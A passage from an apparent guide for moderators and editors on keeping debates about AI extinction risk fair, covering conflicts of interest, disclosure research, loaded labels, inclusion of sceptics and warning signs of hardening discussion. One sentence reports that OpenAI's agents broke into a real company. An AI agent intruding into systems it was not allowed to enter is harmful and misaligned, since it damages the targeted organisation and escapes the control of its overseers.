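| An employee who loses valuable shares by speaking | 20% | 2% | 53% |

The executive's warning is weak evidence, but it still raises the estimate of risk. It would lower the estimate only if executives warned more often about safe models than about dangerous ones. Someone who says "he would say that, wouldn't he?" has a reason to give the warning less weight, but not to believe the opposite. The same reasoning applies to an investor who says rules are unnecessary.

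What industry leaders do is also evidence of what they believe, though people can read too much into it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that if these leaders believed current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. They have not done so, which suggests many of them don't believe it. But a leader who did believe it might also carry on because he expected less careful rivals to take over, as Anthropic argues. One could test which explanation fits by looking at what he does when caution puts his company at little disadvantage, such as whether he supports outside testing that would bind every company equally.

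Disclosing an interest doesn't ensure that people weigh it correctly. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the estimators did not discount the advice enough. By contrast, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) found that American doctors trusted company-funded drug trials less, even when the trials were rigorous.

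It is better to pair each disclosure of interests with something the audience can check. A moderator could ask every speaker who pays them, which policy would benefit them or their employer, and which of their claims an outsider could verify. The forum post on distraction is a fair model. It discloses that its author works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about existential risk, so readers know to look for evidence he might have left out. The post does include the summit, which counts against its own conclusion.

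### Labels and sceptics

"Doomer" is a common name for someone who fears that AI will cause extinction, but it covers people who disagree about much else. Evan Hubinger and Eliezer Yudkowsky are far apart on how likely extinction is, and Dario Amodei and Eli Lifland disagree about a pause. "Accelerationist" can likewise mean someone who expects little danger or someone who expects a great deal but thinks China would win if America slowed down. A writer can replace either label with the person's estimate of the risk or preferred policy, which usually takes a few more words.

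Labels also appear in otherwise careful work. When Hoes announced the experiments' results on social media, she called the fear of extinction "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a blog post by someone who takes that fear seriously, called her wording obnoxious but accepted the finding. Editors' labels can also make things better or worse. The Axios article about Democrats and 2028 appeared under two titles, one mentioning "AI hate" and the other "the AI backlash". Unlike "hate", the word "backlash" allows for people who have reasons for their opposition.

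Discussions of AI risk can also push out sceptics even when nobody insults them. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), the artist and researcher Eryk Salvaggio describes conferences on AI risk where people apologised before raising doubts and insisted they were not sceptics. He thinks the apology gives the speaker credibility by showing loyalty to the group. He also found that people treated talk of "safety" as neutral but saw questions about corporate power as political and therefore unhelpful.

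Salvaggio's essay gives good reasons to keep sceptics in the debate. They ask which harms have evidence behind them and whether an apparent gain in ability is only better presentation. They also point out that people who believe in superhuman AI may trust today's systems too much. But sceptics have to update their views too. In October 2025 he called the technology "fragile, not robust", and nine months later OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. A sceptic can still ask how much that attack owed to a badly isolated test, a question a worried audience might forget. His comparison of the meetings to a church service for someone else's faith also labels the people there, and it will not encourage them to answer him.

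### Signs that a discussion is hardening

A moderator or editor should look for signs that people have stopped considering what the other side says. Anger isn't a reliable sign of this, because people can argue fiercely and still change their minds.

| Sign | What a moderator can do | What an editor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's view on extinction predicts their view on unrelated matters, such as copyright | Take each question separately and collect written answers before discussion | Interview people whose views cut across the camps |
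| People treat concern for one harm as indifference to another | Give each harm its own time, then ask which measures help with both | Compare budgets or hearing days before writing that one crowds out another |
| People reject a proposal before they know what it contains | Read out its main provisions without naming the sponsor | Put what the bill does before who supports it |
| People answer a claim by saying who pays the speaker | Have everyone disclose their interests, then return to the claim | State the interest and also report whether the claim holds up |
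| Labels replace descriptions | Ask what the person thinks will happen and what they want done | Replace the label with an estimate or a policy |
| People apologise for having doubts | Collect questions anonymously and take the doubtful ones first | Ask a sceptic to check the draft |
| Nobody can say what would change their mind | Ask each speaker for one observation that would move their estimate | Print those answers beside the opinions |

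Joel Thayer, who runs a technology policy group in Washington, described one of these signs to Broadband Breakfast. He said people call proposals to limit state AI laws "a gift to big tech" before anyone has seriously discussed their scope. Some of those proposals may fit that description. A moderator could ask the critic which clause favors large tech companies and how to rewrite it. If the critic can answer, the group can discuss the new wording as an amendment.

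If someone makes a threat, the moderator should stop the discussion, make sure the person threatened is safe and tell the police. Editors should report only what the police, a court or their own reporters have confirmed, and say whether the suspect belongs to a group or only shares its opinions. Campaigners and executives can condemn the threat without giving up their own case, and their opponents should not blame everyone who fears AI, or everyone who builds it, for what one person did.
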